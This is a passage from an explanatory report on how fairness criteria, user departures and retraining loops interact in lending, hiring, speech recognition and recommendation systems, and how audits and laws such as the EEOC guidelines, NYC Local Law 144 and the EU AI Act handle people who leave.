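- The applicant would have repaid, and the lender also rejected them at the previous step.
- Among neighbours who are still applying, the lender rejected a larger share of the applicant's own group than of the other group.

The third condition is meant to capture unfair treatment that people observe in others, but it is noisy because each applicant has only two neighbours from the other group. Suppose the lender rejects 30% of both groups at random. There is a 49% chance that both of an applicant's neighbours from the other group got loans, and a 94% chance that at least one of the eight from their own group didn't. Roughly half of rejected applicants would therefore conclude that the lender treats their group worse, even though it treats both groups alike.

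Dankloff and colleagues compared a lender that used no fairness criterion with lenders that used demographic parity, equal opportunity, or a causal constraint based on Hu and Zhang's method. The retention gap is the difference between the percentages of people who remain in each of the two groups. Long-term unfairness is Hu and Zhang's measure of how much a person's group still affects decisions through their accumulated features, and 0 is the fairest score.

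| | Retention gap, step 2 | Retention gap, step 5 | Everyone remaining, step 5 | Long-term unfairness, step 5 | Accuracy, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 15.0% | 0.244 | 73.4% |
| Demographic parity | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 18.0% | 0.610 | 68.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 22.4% | 0.329 | 69.0% |
| Causal constraint | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 24.2% | 0.053 | 68.3% |

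Both static criteria narrowed the retention gap and made long-term unfairness worse. Whether they did harm therefore depends on which column one reads.

Static criteria helped retain the protected group. When the two groups started at the same size, the lender without a criterion kept about 57% of the protected group and 84% of the other at step 2, and about 8% and 22% at step 5. The gap in percentage points shrank only because so few people were left, and the protected group kept falling behind in relative terms. Under either static criterion, at least 16% of the protected group remained at step 5, about twice as many as without one. Demographic parity overcorrected, and the unprotected group left faster.

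Part of this improvement may come from people who got loans they couldn't repay. In this simulation, likely defaulters leave if the lender rejects them and stay otherwise, so lending to more of them raises retention. But the features of those who default get worse, which is the harm Liu and colleagues describe.

A high score in the long-term unfairness column means that people's financial histories still matter a great deal to the lender's decisions. Some of the difference in those histories may come from the drift of 0.2 and 1.0 that Dankloff and colleagues built in. Hu and Zhang's measure treats everyone as a member of the disadvantaged group, so it leaves out any help that the lender gives that group through an easier threshold. Demographic parity can therefore score 0.610 even though the two groups have similar acceptance rates by definition.

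The causal constraint did best on this measure, which is unsurprising because both come from Hu and Zhang. Its small retention gap is more informative because the lender wasn't optimising for it. But that gap is only a few points smaller than the one under equal opportunity, and with about 500 test applicants in each group, chance could produce a difference of that size.

Dankloff and colleagues also ran the simulation with nobody leaving. The lender without a criterion then had higher long-term unfairness than when applicants could leave. Some of its apparent fairness had come from *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a system only by the people who stay, because disadvantaged applicants who left were no longer counted. Lenders using either static criterion still scored worse than the lender without one. The four policies ranked in the same order in Hu and Zhang's own five-round simulation,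 in which nobody left.

Dankloff and colleagues call their results preliminary. They haven't yet tried real data, other network sizes or a rival lender. No newcomers arrive in the simulation, so the population can only shrink, and even the best policy lost three-quarters of its applicants in five steps. The simulation is good evidence that a criterion can improve retention while worsening another measure, but we can infer little about any actual lender from its numbers.

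### Fairness as an investment

A criterion that costs a lender money at first may cost it little in the long run. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study a model much like Liu and colleagues' over one round and over many. They call a policy fair if the gap between the groups' average scores afterwards is below a set limit. The *price of fairness* is the share of its profit that the lender loses, in the worst case, by meeting this requirement.

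Keeping two groups' average scores close can take away almost all of a lender's profit in a single round. In one example, everyone in the first group is certain to repay, and everyone in the second is just likely enough to repay for the lender to break even. The groups start with nearly the same score, but loans would raise the first group's score much more, so the lender has to refuse most of its profitable customers to keep the averages close. This levelling down does nothing for the second group. Jabbari and Wang prove that the loss can be just as large when the two groups' score distributions are nearly identical.

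Over many rounds, the lender can instead lend to everyone whose score will rise on average, even if it loses money on some of them at first. As they repay, their scores rise and they become profitable. The early losses are limited, so they matter less the longer the lender continues. A loss equal to 10 rounds of profit is half of what the lender would earn in 20 rounds, but 5% of what it would earn in 200. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price approaches zero, or a small value that depends on how often borrowers fail.

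The proofs depend on favorable assumptions. In one version, every borrower the lender invests in is very unlikely to default, and each success cuts the risk of default to a third or less. In the other, the lender observes several loans to a person before updating the score, and the expected change is positive at every score, so nobody is a bad candidate for a loan. The limit on the gap also has to be loose enough to allow for people the lender never serves.

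Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap, and it earned more than a short-sighted lender and two lenders that limited the gap. But the payoffs listed for these data contradict one of the paper's assumptions. The lender breaks even on a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying, while the borrower needs an 87.5% chance to benefit. A short-sighted lender can then profit from loans that lower people's scores, which may explain some of that lender's poor performance.

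Liu and colleagues analysed only one round of decisions, although Jabbari and Wang say they showed the effects of enforcing static criteria repeatedly. Liu and colleagues left longer periods aside because other economic changes might then matter more than the bank's decisions. Jabbari and Wang do study repeated decisions, but they don't test demographic parity or equal opportunity in their experiments, and nobody in their model leaves. Their result is a reason not to judge a fairness requirement by the loss it causes in the first round, but it doesn't show whether either static criterion eventually does better than no criterion.

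Departures would also weaken the case for investing. A lender that accepts losses on a borrower for three years recovers them only if the borrower is still a customer in the fourth year. By then, the people it has helped most will have good scores, and other lenders will want to lend to them.

### A feedback loop in language models

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also found two measures moving in opposite directions in language models that learn from their own output (*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*). A developer collects users' prompts, has the current model answer them, and trains the next model on the answers, so disparity amplification can occur here too.

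In one task, Wang and colleagues had models continue news articles. They treated right-leaning articles as the advantaged group and lowered the other group's share of the training data from 40% to 22% over three generations. A classifier then judged the political leaning of each model's continuations of 1,000 articles, half from each side, so about 50% of an unbiased model's continuations should be right-leaning. When they fine-tuned each Llama 3.1 model from the previous one, using model-generated text, the right-leaning share rose from 56% to 71%. With human-written articles instead, it rose only to 60%.

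Another task was to solve mathematics problems, with school exam problems as the advantaged group and olympiad problems as the disadvantaged one. The accuracy gap between the groups narrowed, but the models were getting worse overall, so this was levelling down too. A developer who checked only the gap would have seen an improvement.

The study is weaker evidence about departures than its design suggests. Wang and colleagues lowered the group's share on a fixed schedule, so no real users left. The shrinking share also seems to have mattered less than the use of generated text. In a test with Llama 2, right-leaning continuations rose from 58% to 74% when the other group's share fell, but to 75% when its share stayed the same and only the prompts were new. With a training method based on pairs of better and worse answers, the bias didn't rise.

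Wang and colleagues didn't test a static criterion, so they can't show whether one would do harm. Their remedy instead changes the training data: the developer generates several answers to each prompt, keeps the best according to a set of rules, and draws more examples from the disadvantaged group. This reduced bias the most on the news task. It makes up for missing data but gives the people who left no reason to return.

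### What decides whether a criterion helps or harms

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different outcomes. When a lender accepts someone who will probably default, Liu and colleagues count it as a loss, because the person's credit score is likely to fall. In a model where rejections drive people away, the same decision counts as a gain, because the person stays. Demographic parity often leads to more such loans, so it tends to look harmful in models that track scores and helpful in models that track who stays. Borrowers care about both outcomes, so a model that includes only one isn't enough to determine whether they are better off.

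The comparison also depends on how well the group would do without a criterion. In Liu and colleagues' model, the unconstrained bank never lowers a group's average score because it is more cautious than borrowers need it to be. That makes its policy hard to improve on. If high interest let a lender earn as much on a repaid loan as it lost on a default, it would lend to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but borrowers would still need a 67% chance to benefit. Maximizing profit could then lower a group's scores, and a criterion that made the lender accept fewer people from that group might help the group. Training without a criterion can also make users leave. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, a classifier trained this way drove out almost an entire group.

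When decisions change people's qualifications, whether a static criterion does better or worse than no criterion depends on how they change them. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, give conditions under which an unconstrained policy makes the groups equally qualified, and show that demographic parity can then break that equality. In what they consider more realistic cases, the unconstrained policy doesn't produce equality, and demographic parity sometimes does, while improving every group. Paaßen and colleagues' favourable result for demographic parity is one of these cases, since acceptance always helps a group in their model. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, find that static criteria can reduce or increase inequality, depending on what drives changes in qualification and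 how features differ between groups.

Whether a static criterion drives away more people than having no criterion depends on why people leave. In the running example, if people leave because of errors, group B ends up with 39 fewer customers under equal opportunity than with no criterion. If they leave because of rejections, the group settles at 250 customers either way.

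## What makes people leave, and whether it differs between groups

Most of the models so far assume that people are more likely to leave a service that treats them worse. For a speech recogniser to amplify a disparity, however, it has to make more errors for some group, members of that group have to notice, some have to leave because of the errors, and the next model has to serve the group worse because they left. The evidence is strongest that quality is unequal and weakest that departures make the next model worse for the group.

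### Unequal quality

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by *word error rate*, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in Caribbean English. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the research, finds that studies consistently report higher error rates for speakers of that dialect. *AfriVox-v2* found that newer systems still have large gaps for African accents.

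Language models have a similar gap between languages. They work best in "high-resource" languages, which have a lot of text online, and *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites several benchmark studies in which performance drops considerably in languages with less text. The paper also notes that we know much less about which languages people use with these systems. Someone who speaks a low-resource language at home may write to a chatbot in English, so a benchmark gap can overstate the difference in what people experience.

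### Whether people notice

A speaker can see that a transcript is wrong, but not how often the recogniser fails for other people. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented US dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. About 54% reported that voice technology excluded them culturally, ethnically or racially, and 51% said it took their speech out of context. One Atlanta participant had noticed that people around them who weren't people of color had no trouble with the technology.

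The survey is good evidence that many people notice errors and connect them with how they speak. It doesn't show that they notice more than other users do, because Liang and Wassink didn't survey speakers of standard American English. Some participants also blamed themselves, and someone who thinks "what am I doing wrong" may try harder instead of looking for a better product.

Unfair treatment is harder to notice in lending and hiring, where rejected applicants don't know who else applied or whether the decision was a mistake, so they have to guess whether their group had anything to do with it. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which recruiters chose candidates for a coding task. When recruiters could see gender, they were about two percentage points less likely to hire a woman than a man with the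 same résumé. Women were more likely than men to think gender had contributed to their rejection. Candidates of either gender who overrated their own test scores were also more likely to think so.

### From a bad experience to leaving

Half of the participants in Liang and Wassink's survey of voice technology users said they stop using the technology when it fails to understand them. The figure ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson. But everyone in the survey still used voice technology regularly, so many probably meant that they give up on a task or a particular product. The survey can't provide a retention rate because it didn't include anyone who had abandoned voice technology altogether, and its answers come from the people most willing to put up with errors.

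Data on whole countries include people who don't use AI at all. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's estimates of AI use among working-age people in 147 economies. In countries where the main language is low-resource, 9.9% used AI tools in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the countries. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age structure, Misra and colleagues estimated that language accounted for 2.1 percentage points of it (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). By this estimate, about 12% rather than 10% of working-age people in those countries would use AI if language weren't a barrier.

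The estimate is fragile. Two of the three alternative methods that Misra and colleagues tried gave intervals that just include zero, and the weighting leaves the equivalent of only about 21 comparison countries. They also classify each country by one dominant language, although many people speak several, and they don't adjust for literacy. Most importantly, they measured adoption, so someone who has never tried a chatbot counts the same as someone who tried one, got poor answers and left.

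Wikipedia records who edits, so researchers can see who stops. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) studied new editors and counted them as staying if they made an edit two to six months after their first session. To exclude vandals, they and some volunteers read the first edits of a random sample and kept 1,708 newcomers who seemed to be acting in good faith. Newcomers had 39% lower odds of staying if another editor had reverted (undone) one of their first edits. If the revert came through an automated tool, the odds were about an eighth of that reduced level.

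The data from this sample are compatible with anything from almost no additional effect of tools to a 99% reduction in the odds. In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, which includes vandals, a tool roughly halved the odds again. People still made most of these decisions. The program Huggle, for instance, lined up suspicious edits for a volunteer, who accepted or rejected each with one click. When newcomers tried to discuss a reversal, Huggle users replied only 7% of the time, compared with more than half for editors who didn't use tools. The tools may therefore have driven people away by making rejection impersonal, even when a person decided.

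Reversals also explain only a small part of Wikipedia's decline. Between the first halves of 2006 and 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers with a reverted edit rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share who stayed fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Even if every reverted newcomer had left, the additional reversals would account for at most about three of those 14 points. Other factors must also have driven newcomers away, perhaps the deletion of new articles or the growing number of rules. Halfaker and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, so their study supports the link between rejection and departure but doesn't show whether it is stronger for some groups.

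### The same rejection, a different response

The best evidence on differences between groups comes from job applicants. *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) reports an experiment with a temporary staffing company in India that screened profiles and interviewed candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the wording of the text message sent to rejected candidates, then recorded who applied for another job through the company within two months. The analysis covers 1,438 women and 6,319 men.

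| Reason given in the rejection message | Women who reapplied | Men who reapplied |
|---|---|---|
| Other candidates were a closer match | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| Other candidates were better qualified | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| No reason | 7.3% | 12.9% |

Telling women that others were a closer match raised their reapplication rate by 3.7 points compared with the other two messages, with a standard error of 1.65. The wording made no significant difference to men. Since the company assigned the messages at random, this is good evidence that the way people are told about a decision can affect retention, even when the decision is the same. It is weaker evidence that rejection itself discourages women more than men, because there was no comparison group of candidates who weren't rejected, and women may have been less likely to apply for a second job anyway.

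Other studies also find that women are less likely to return. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017), in *Leaning Out*, combined an executive search firm's records with a survey and an experiment, and found that women were less willing than men to consider a company that had rejected them. According to Business Standard's *Vantage point* (2017), the study covered more than 10,000 executives in the UK, and rejection deterred women 1.5 times as strongly as men. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo's explanation is that women are a minority in senior jobs, which makes them less sure that they belong and more concerned about whether the process was fair.

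Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 700,000 applications for freelance work, in which women rejected for IT jobs were less likely to reapply than rejected men. *The power of persistence* (WashU Olin Business School, 2024) reports that women applying for US patents were 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points less likely than men to continue after an early rejection, and that such differences in abandonment accounted for over half of the gender gap in issued patents. Employers and patent examiners made these decisions, so neither finding shows how people respond to a model's decisions.

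In a study by Boring and colleagues, all candidates learned that a recruiter would have turned them down, and overall, willingness to apply again fell by about the same amount for women and men. But women's willingness fell twice as much when the recruiter hadn't been able to see their gender or age. They could no longer attribute the rejection to bias, so they took it as stronger evidence that they weren't qualified. Hiding gender had initially made women more willing to apply, and rejection then cancelled part of that gain.

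This experiment used human recruiters in a simulated labour market with small payments. If its result carries over to algorithms, a model that applicants believe to be fair could discourage rejected women more than a process they distrust. Boring and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Avery and colleagues in which AI-assisted hiring increased the proportion of women who completed applications for a male-dominated technology job. That study doesn't show whether women rejected with the AI's help applied again.

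### What follows for demographic parity

When groups respond differently to rejection, equal rejection rates don't keep them at equal sizes. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of both women and men each round, and everyone it accepts stays. If 20% of rejected men and 30% of rejected women leave, matching the ratio of 1.5 from the study of executives, then 6% of all men and 9% of all women leave each round. With 100 arrivals from each group each round, the lender ends up with about 1,667 men and 1,111 women.

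A more generous or a stricter lender would have the same proportions. The share of a group that leaves is

```
share who leave = rejection rate × share of rejected people who leave
```

Under demographic parity, the lender rejects both groups at the same rate, so the rate doesn't affect each group's share of customers. Raising it from 5% to 60% changes the total number of customers, but women still make up 40% of them.

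A pool of job candidates works differently, because people leave it when they get a job. It consists of newcomers and rejected candidates who reapply. If 80% of rejected men and 70% of rejected women reapply, and equal numbers of men and women join for the first time, women's share of the pool settles at 48% when employers reject half of all candidates and at 43% when they reject 90%. *Reject and resubmit* (Fernandez-Mateo, Rubineau and Kuppuswamy, 2023) analyses this problem with a more general model and data from executive search, patents and crowdfunding. Differences in reapplication had a large effect where rejection rates were high and hardly any effect in some other settings.

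For this reason, Fernandez-Mateo recommends lowering the rejection rate for everyone, according to London Business School's *Rejection matters*. For example, an employer could give people a realistic preview of the job so that fewer unsuitable candidates apply. This would help in a job pool, but it wouldn't change the proportions among the lender's customers. To change those, the lender would have to change how rejected women respond, perhaps by rewording its messages, or accept more women and violate demographic parity.

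### Participation that depends on the past

In the simple retention function, people respond only to how the current model treats them. The iFlex trial in Norway, which gave households incentives to cut their electricity use at certain times, suggests that participation also depends on what happened earlier. *Fairness as an Investment* (Chen and Xu, 2026) found that households that had responded more on recent occasions made larger cuts on the next one. The relationship flattened off, so a little recent activity made more difference to an inactive household than to a very active one.

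Chen and Xu use this pattern to model a company that pays households to supply or save electricity. In their model, a household's engagement S is a running average of how much the company has used it, and this determines how much it can offer next time:

```
next S        = β × S + (1 − β) × amount supplied this time
availability  = 1 − exp(−6 × next S)
```

Suppose two households have engagement levels of 0.1 and 0.5. Their availability is 0.45 and 0.95, or 1.40 in total. If the company had spread its requests evenly and both were at 0.3, each would have an availability of 0.83, or 1.67 in total. A company that always calls on the cheapest households therefore loses capacity that it may need later. In simulations with 257 households, moderately equal treatment raised long-run profit, but very equal treatment could lower it because the company used its cheapest households too little.

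The trial only suggests that treatment matters, because Chen and Xu compare households by their own past responses. A family with someone at home all day may respond every time, however often the company has called on it before. To show that treatment matters, the company would have to assign opportunities at random and see whether households that got more of them took part more later. The 6 in the formula comes from only the 54 or so households whose behaviour fitted the curve reasonably well, and the profits are simulated. The data do support making a retention function depend partly on the past, since households with the same current incentive responded differently depending on their recent record.

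### Whether departures make the next model worse

Speech recognisers do improve with more recordings from a group. *TRIDENT* describes a study by Madden and colleagues, who collected about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois. Whisper, a widely used recogniser, had a word error rate of 89% on Patois before further training. After training on these recordings, a smaller version of Whisper got this down to 30%. Madden and colleagues also estimated how the error rate depends on the amount of data, D, for a model of a given size:

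```
word error rate  is proportional to  D^(−0.269)
```

Halving the data raises the error rate by about a fifth, which gives a rough idea of how strong the feedback might be. In the original example, 200 minority speakers faced an error rate of 26%, 40 more arrived each round, and the group settled at 154 if the model never changed. If the developer retrains on current users only, and the group's error rate follows this relationship, the group settles at about 140 with an error rate of 28.6%, so retraining makes the decline worse but doesn't make the group collapse.

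This calculation leaves out the smaller weight that average-loss training gives to a shrinking group. The autocomplete study showed that the mix of training data affects how well a model serves each dialect, but Hashimoto and colleagues chose the mix themselves. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because a developer that keeps old recordings doesn't lose them when the speakers leave, so departures only slow the growth of its data. The developer can also pay for new recordings. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75% of participants said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition of diverse dialects.

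There is little evidence that the last step happens outside simulations. If this kind of loop were strong across whole countries, the gap in AI use between low-resource-language countries and others should widen over time. Misra and colleagues found an adjusted change of only 0.08 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. But this is one year of data, and the confidence interval runs from −1.21 to 2.00, so the gap could still be growing quickly.

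### What the simple retention function leaves out

People who have no alternative may stay however bad the service is, and change how they speak to make it work. Most of the participants in Liang and Wassink's survey repeated themselves when a speech recogniser failed, and many spoke more slowly or changed their words. One said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." The retention rate counts these people the same as satisfied customers. A group's data can also become less useful even if nobody leaves, because a model trained on these recordings learns how people speak to machines and may get no better at recognising their ordinary speech.

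Habit delays departures and can also make them permanent. Someone may tolerate errors for months, then leave after one more, so a developer who compares this month's errors with this month's departures will underestimate the effect of errors. Liang and Wassink cite a study by Pospisil and colleagues in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much effort and worry would never return to them. If that is right, a developer who later improves the model will win back few of the people it lost, and the number of users will depend on how bad the service used to be as well as on its current error rate.

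Price also matters. About 63% of participants in the survey said they would pay for a recogniser that understood diverse dialects better, ranging from 54% in Miami Beach to 81% on the Gulf Coast. Fewer would probably pay in practice, but the answers suggest that two groups with the same error rate could leave at different rates because one can more easily afford a better product.

People also learn from others. A borrower whose friends were all turned down may expect a refusal and never apply, so the lender records neither a rejection nor a departure. Dankloff and colleagues' simulation omits such people because it lets only rejected applicants leave. Boring and colleagues observed the effect of expectations more directly. Before anyone had rejected them, candidates who expected discrimination against their gender or age were more willing to apply when the recruiter couldn't see either.

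When any of these influences differs between groups, equalising errors leaves a gap in retention, even if the developer is right that people leave because of errors.

### An experiment on the whole loop

None of these studies follows all four steps in one deployed system. The developer of a speech recogniser could do so with an experiment across many cities, giving each city its own copy of the recogniser and retraining it on recordings from that city. The copies would need to be separate because users who share a model also share its training data. In an ordinary A/B test, which assigns individual users, keeping more minority speakers in one half would improve the model for the other half too.

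The developer would first pay for extra recordings and use them to improve recognition of the minority dialect in a random half of the cities. Surveys and usage records would show whether minority speakers there noticed the improvement and were more likely to stay. In a separate set of cities, the developer would make a similar improvement for majority speakers. The developer could then compare how the two groups respond to the same change in error rate, a comparison that none of the studies of speech or language above allows.

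To test the last step, the developer would need to separate departures from their effect on training. It could randomly divide the cities that still have the original recogniser into two halves. In one half, it would retrain as usual on the users who remain. In the other, it would replace the recordings lost through departures with paid ones from similar speakers and keep the minority's weight in training constant. Every few months it would test all the models on the same recordings, including some from people who had since left. If departures make the model worse, the minority's error rate should rise in the first half relative to the second. If there is no such difference, people may still be leaving because of bad service, but their leaving doesn't keep the service bad.

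Such an experiment would need thousands of minority speakers and at least a year, since people can take months to give up on a product. It would also tend to exaggerate the feedback, because a model for one city learns from fewer recordings than a national one, so each speaker who leaves affects it more. The developer could reduce this problem by starting every city's model from the same large model and retraining only part of it.

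## Whether audits and laws count the people who have left

An experiment across many cities is expensive, so most developers will rely on audits. An auditor usually takes a sample of recent users or applicants and compares how well the system served each group. Anyone who had already given up is missing from the sample. If bad service drove them away, the audit has survivorship bias.

### How a score improves when the model doesn't

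Suppose 100 people from one group start using a speech recogniser every month. It gets 10% of words wrong for half of them and 50% for the other half, perhaps because the two halves come from different regions. Each month, the share of users who leave each half equals that half's error rate. The model never changes, and newcomers always face an average error rate of 30%.

| Month | Well-served users | Badly served users | Average error rate, current users |
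|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 95 | 75 | 27.6% |
| 5 | 205 | 97 | 22.8% |
| 10 | 326 | 100 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 439 | 100 | 17.4% |
| Long run | 500 | 100 | 16.7% |

The measured error rate falls by almost half because well-served people stay for ten months on average and badly served people for only two.

This can also mislead an auditor who compares groups. Suppose a second group also has 100 newcomers a month, everyone in it faces an error rate of 20%, and it settles at 500 users. An auditor would conclude that the recogniser serves the first group better, at 16.7% against 20%, although the first group's newcomers face 30%. Counting users doesn't reveal the problem, since the first group has 600. Nor does following newcomers for ten months, because about 17% of the first group's remain by then and only 11% of the second's. The problem shows up in the first month, when 30%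 of the first group's newcomers leave, compared with 20% of the second's.

A developer could correct the figure from its own records. Once user numbers are steady, 50 people leave each half of the first group every month. Those leaving are therefore split between the halves in the same way as newcomers, and their average error rate before they left was 30%. Measuring newcomers directly is safer while a product is still growing.

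An improvement can also look like a decline in quality. If the developer halves the error rate for the badly served people to 25%, the average error rate for current users immediately drops from 16.7% to 12.5%. It then rises to 14.3% because more of the badly served people stay.

### Parity after most of a group has gone

A static criterion can go from failing to passing in the same way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* includes a simulation of a platform with 1,000 users and one item to recommend. On a scale from 0 to 1, average interest in the item is 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The platform recommends the item to people it predicts will be interested, without using their group. Everyone else gets nothing and leaves, and new users replace them in proportion to the groups' current shares, as in De Pasquale and colleagues' example.

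The second group starts with 504 users and has 89 after 10,000 steps, or 8.9% of the total. Its size then stays about the same, because the remaining users are interested in the item. Given the distributions of interest, the platform would at first recommend the item to roughly nine in ten people in the first group and one in ten in the second. It would therefore fail a test of demographic parity by a wide margin. By the end, almost everyone still in either group gets the recommendation, so the platform passes the test.

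The audit pass is so clear partly because newcomers resemble the existing users and stop arriving once nobody leaves. If a fixed number of people from each group arrived every round, an auditor would still see some people who got nothing.

According to the same work, this kind of loop is hard to detect in speech recognition because the developer gets no more recordings from people who have left. A lender also can't calculate a true positive rate that includes rejected applicants who never come back, because it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid.

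### Tests that end too early

Developers often use an A/B test to decide whether to adopt a change. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows that such a test can favour a change that later causes the platform to lose users.

In Ma's model, newcomers arrive at a constant rate, half in a well-served segment and half in a badly served one. A person's chance of leaving is one minus the quality of their recommendations, multiplied by a personal factor of 1/4 or 3/4 that the platform can't observe. In one example, a new algorithm raises quality for the badly served segment from 25% to 44% and lowers it for the well-served segment from 75% to 70%. The figures below follow from Ma's formulas, assuming 100 newcomers per round.

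| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first-round test | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, current users | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Share of users who leave each round | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Users | 711 | 711 | 686 |
| Badly served segment's share of users | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Average quality, newcomers | 50% | 57% | 57% |

The new algorithm does better on both quality and departures in the test, but the platform ends up with fewer users. The test measures the mix of users that the old algorithm produced, and that mix changes slowly. In Ma's simulation, the number of users rises for two rounds and stays above its old level until the seventh. Ma says it is unclear whether even a published test that ran for 150 days was long enough.

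A simple correction in this example is to divide each segment's 50 newcomers by its departure rate. In the test, 11.1% of the well-served segment and 21.1% of the other leave each round, so the correction gives about 449 and 237 users, which are the correct long-run numbers. This works because the new algorithm changes everyone's chance of leaving within a segment by the same factor. If the algorithm drove away mainly the least committed people, the estimate would be wrong.

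The test may still have picked the fairer algorithm. Newcomers get better recommendations on average, and the gap in quality between the segments falls from 50 points to 27. The long-run average is lower partly because more people from the badly served segment stay. A developer who rejected the new algorithm because of that lower average would keep the one that drives those people out. Ma doesn't discuss fairness, and the segments are not demographic groups. But the example shows that waiting longer doesn't remove survivorship bias, so the developer also has to look at results for newcomers.

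### Applicants who withdraw

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so the result depends on who counts as an applicant. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, which accompanies the 1978 guidelines, leaves people who voluntarily withdraw out of the adverse impact calculation.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires an automated video interview. Ten men and 40 women withdraw when they learn about the interview, and the employer hires 36 of the remaining men and 24 of the remaining women. Both selection rates among those who stayed are 40%, so the ratio is 1. Among everyone who applied, the rates are 36% and 24%, and the ratio of 0.67 would fail.

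The EEOC's guidelines can take this into account through an exception for employers that disproportionately discourage applicants from one group. This exception comes closer to addressing departures than any of the static criteria do, but the guidelines don't specify how to measure discouragement or how much is too much.

The exception for small numbers works in the opposite direction. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 200 men and 35% of 200 women. The difference is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If only 40 women apply and the rates stay the same, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of two. An employer that discourages women from applying can make its treatment of the women who still apply harder to challenge.

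These provisions may soon lapse, because the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda listed January 2027 as the effective date for rescinding the interpretive parts, and the EEOC says this wouldn't affect how other agencies apply them. OPM, the federal personnel agency, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. Court decisions interpreting the employment discrimination statute still stand.

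### People who never applied

In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court dealt with people who were missing from an employer's records. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. National figures showed that these requirements would exclude more than 40% of women and less than 1% of men. The state objected that the figures didn't describe its actual applicants. The court accepted them anyway, reasoning that people who know they can't meet a requirement may not apply, so the applicants may not represent everyone who could do the job.

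*Teamsters v. United States* concerned a trucking company that kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its better driving jobs. The court held that people who had never applied could receive compensation, because a known policy of discrimination can deter applications. But each had to prove they would have applied if the company hadn't discriminated.

The reasoning in *Dothard* supports an audit that looks beyond current applicants. That reasoning is easiest to apply when a requirement is public, because anyone can calculate whom it excludes. A hiring model usually has no published threshold, and people form an impression of it from their own rejections or their friends'. Under *Teamsters*, someone who stopped applying would have to show why, which is difficult if they never knew how the model worked. Both cases concern employment, so they give no rights to a customer who abandons a speech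 recogniser.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits lenders from making statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on grounds such as race or sex, from applying for credit. Its official commentary extended this to other acts and practices aimed at prospective applicants. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed limiting the prohibition to statements and removing liability for disparate impact from the regulation. A lender can lose a group by repeatedly and wrongly rejecting its members without ever making a discouraging statement, so the narrower rule would not cover the kind of departure that Zhang and colleagues model.

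### New York's annual audits and the EU's monitoring rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish the number of applicants in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, along with each category's selection or scoring rate and its ratio to the highest rate, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

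Like the four-fifths rule, the ratios don't account for people who have left, but the published counts can show a decline. If the number of Black women who apply falls from 500 to 300 between two audits while the total stays the same, anyone who compares the counts can see the drop. But the law doesn't require the auditor to compare years or explain the change. An auditor may also leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. A group that shrank from 2.5% to 1.9% of applicants could therefore be left out of the main results just when its decline needed attention.

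The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closer to regulating the loop. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, which the Act calls feedback loops. Disparity amplification seems to fit this description, since bad service determines who supplies the next round of data. But the article doesn't mention people leaving, and it is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it privately and releases a new version every few months.

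Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. A provider could satisfy this with error rates for current users. In the two-region example, such a provider would report that its error rate fell steadily from 30% to 16.7%.

Hiring and credit scoring count as high-risk under the Act, but an ordinary consumer speech recogniser doesn't. These obligations were originally due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

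### What an audit could record

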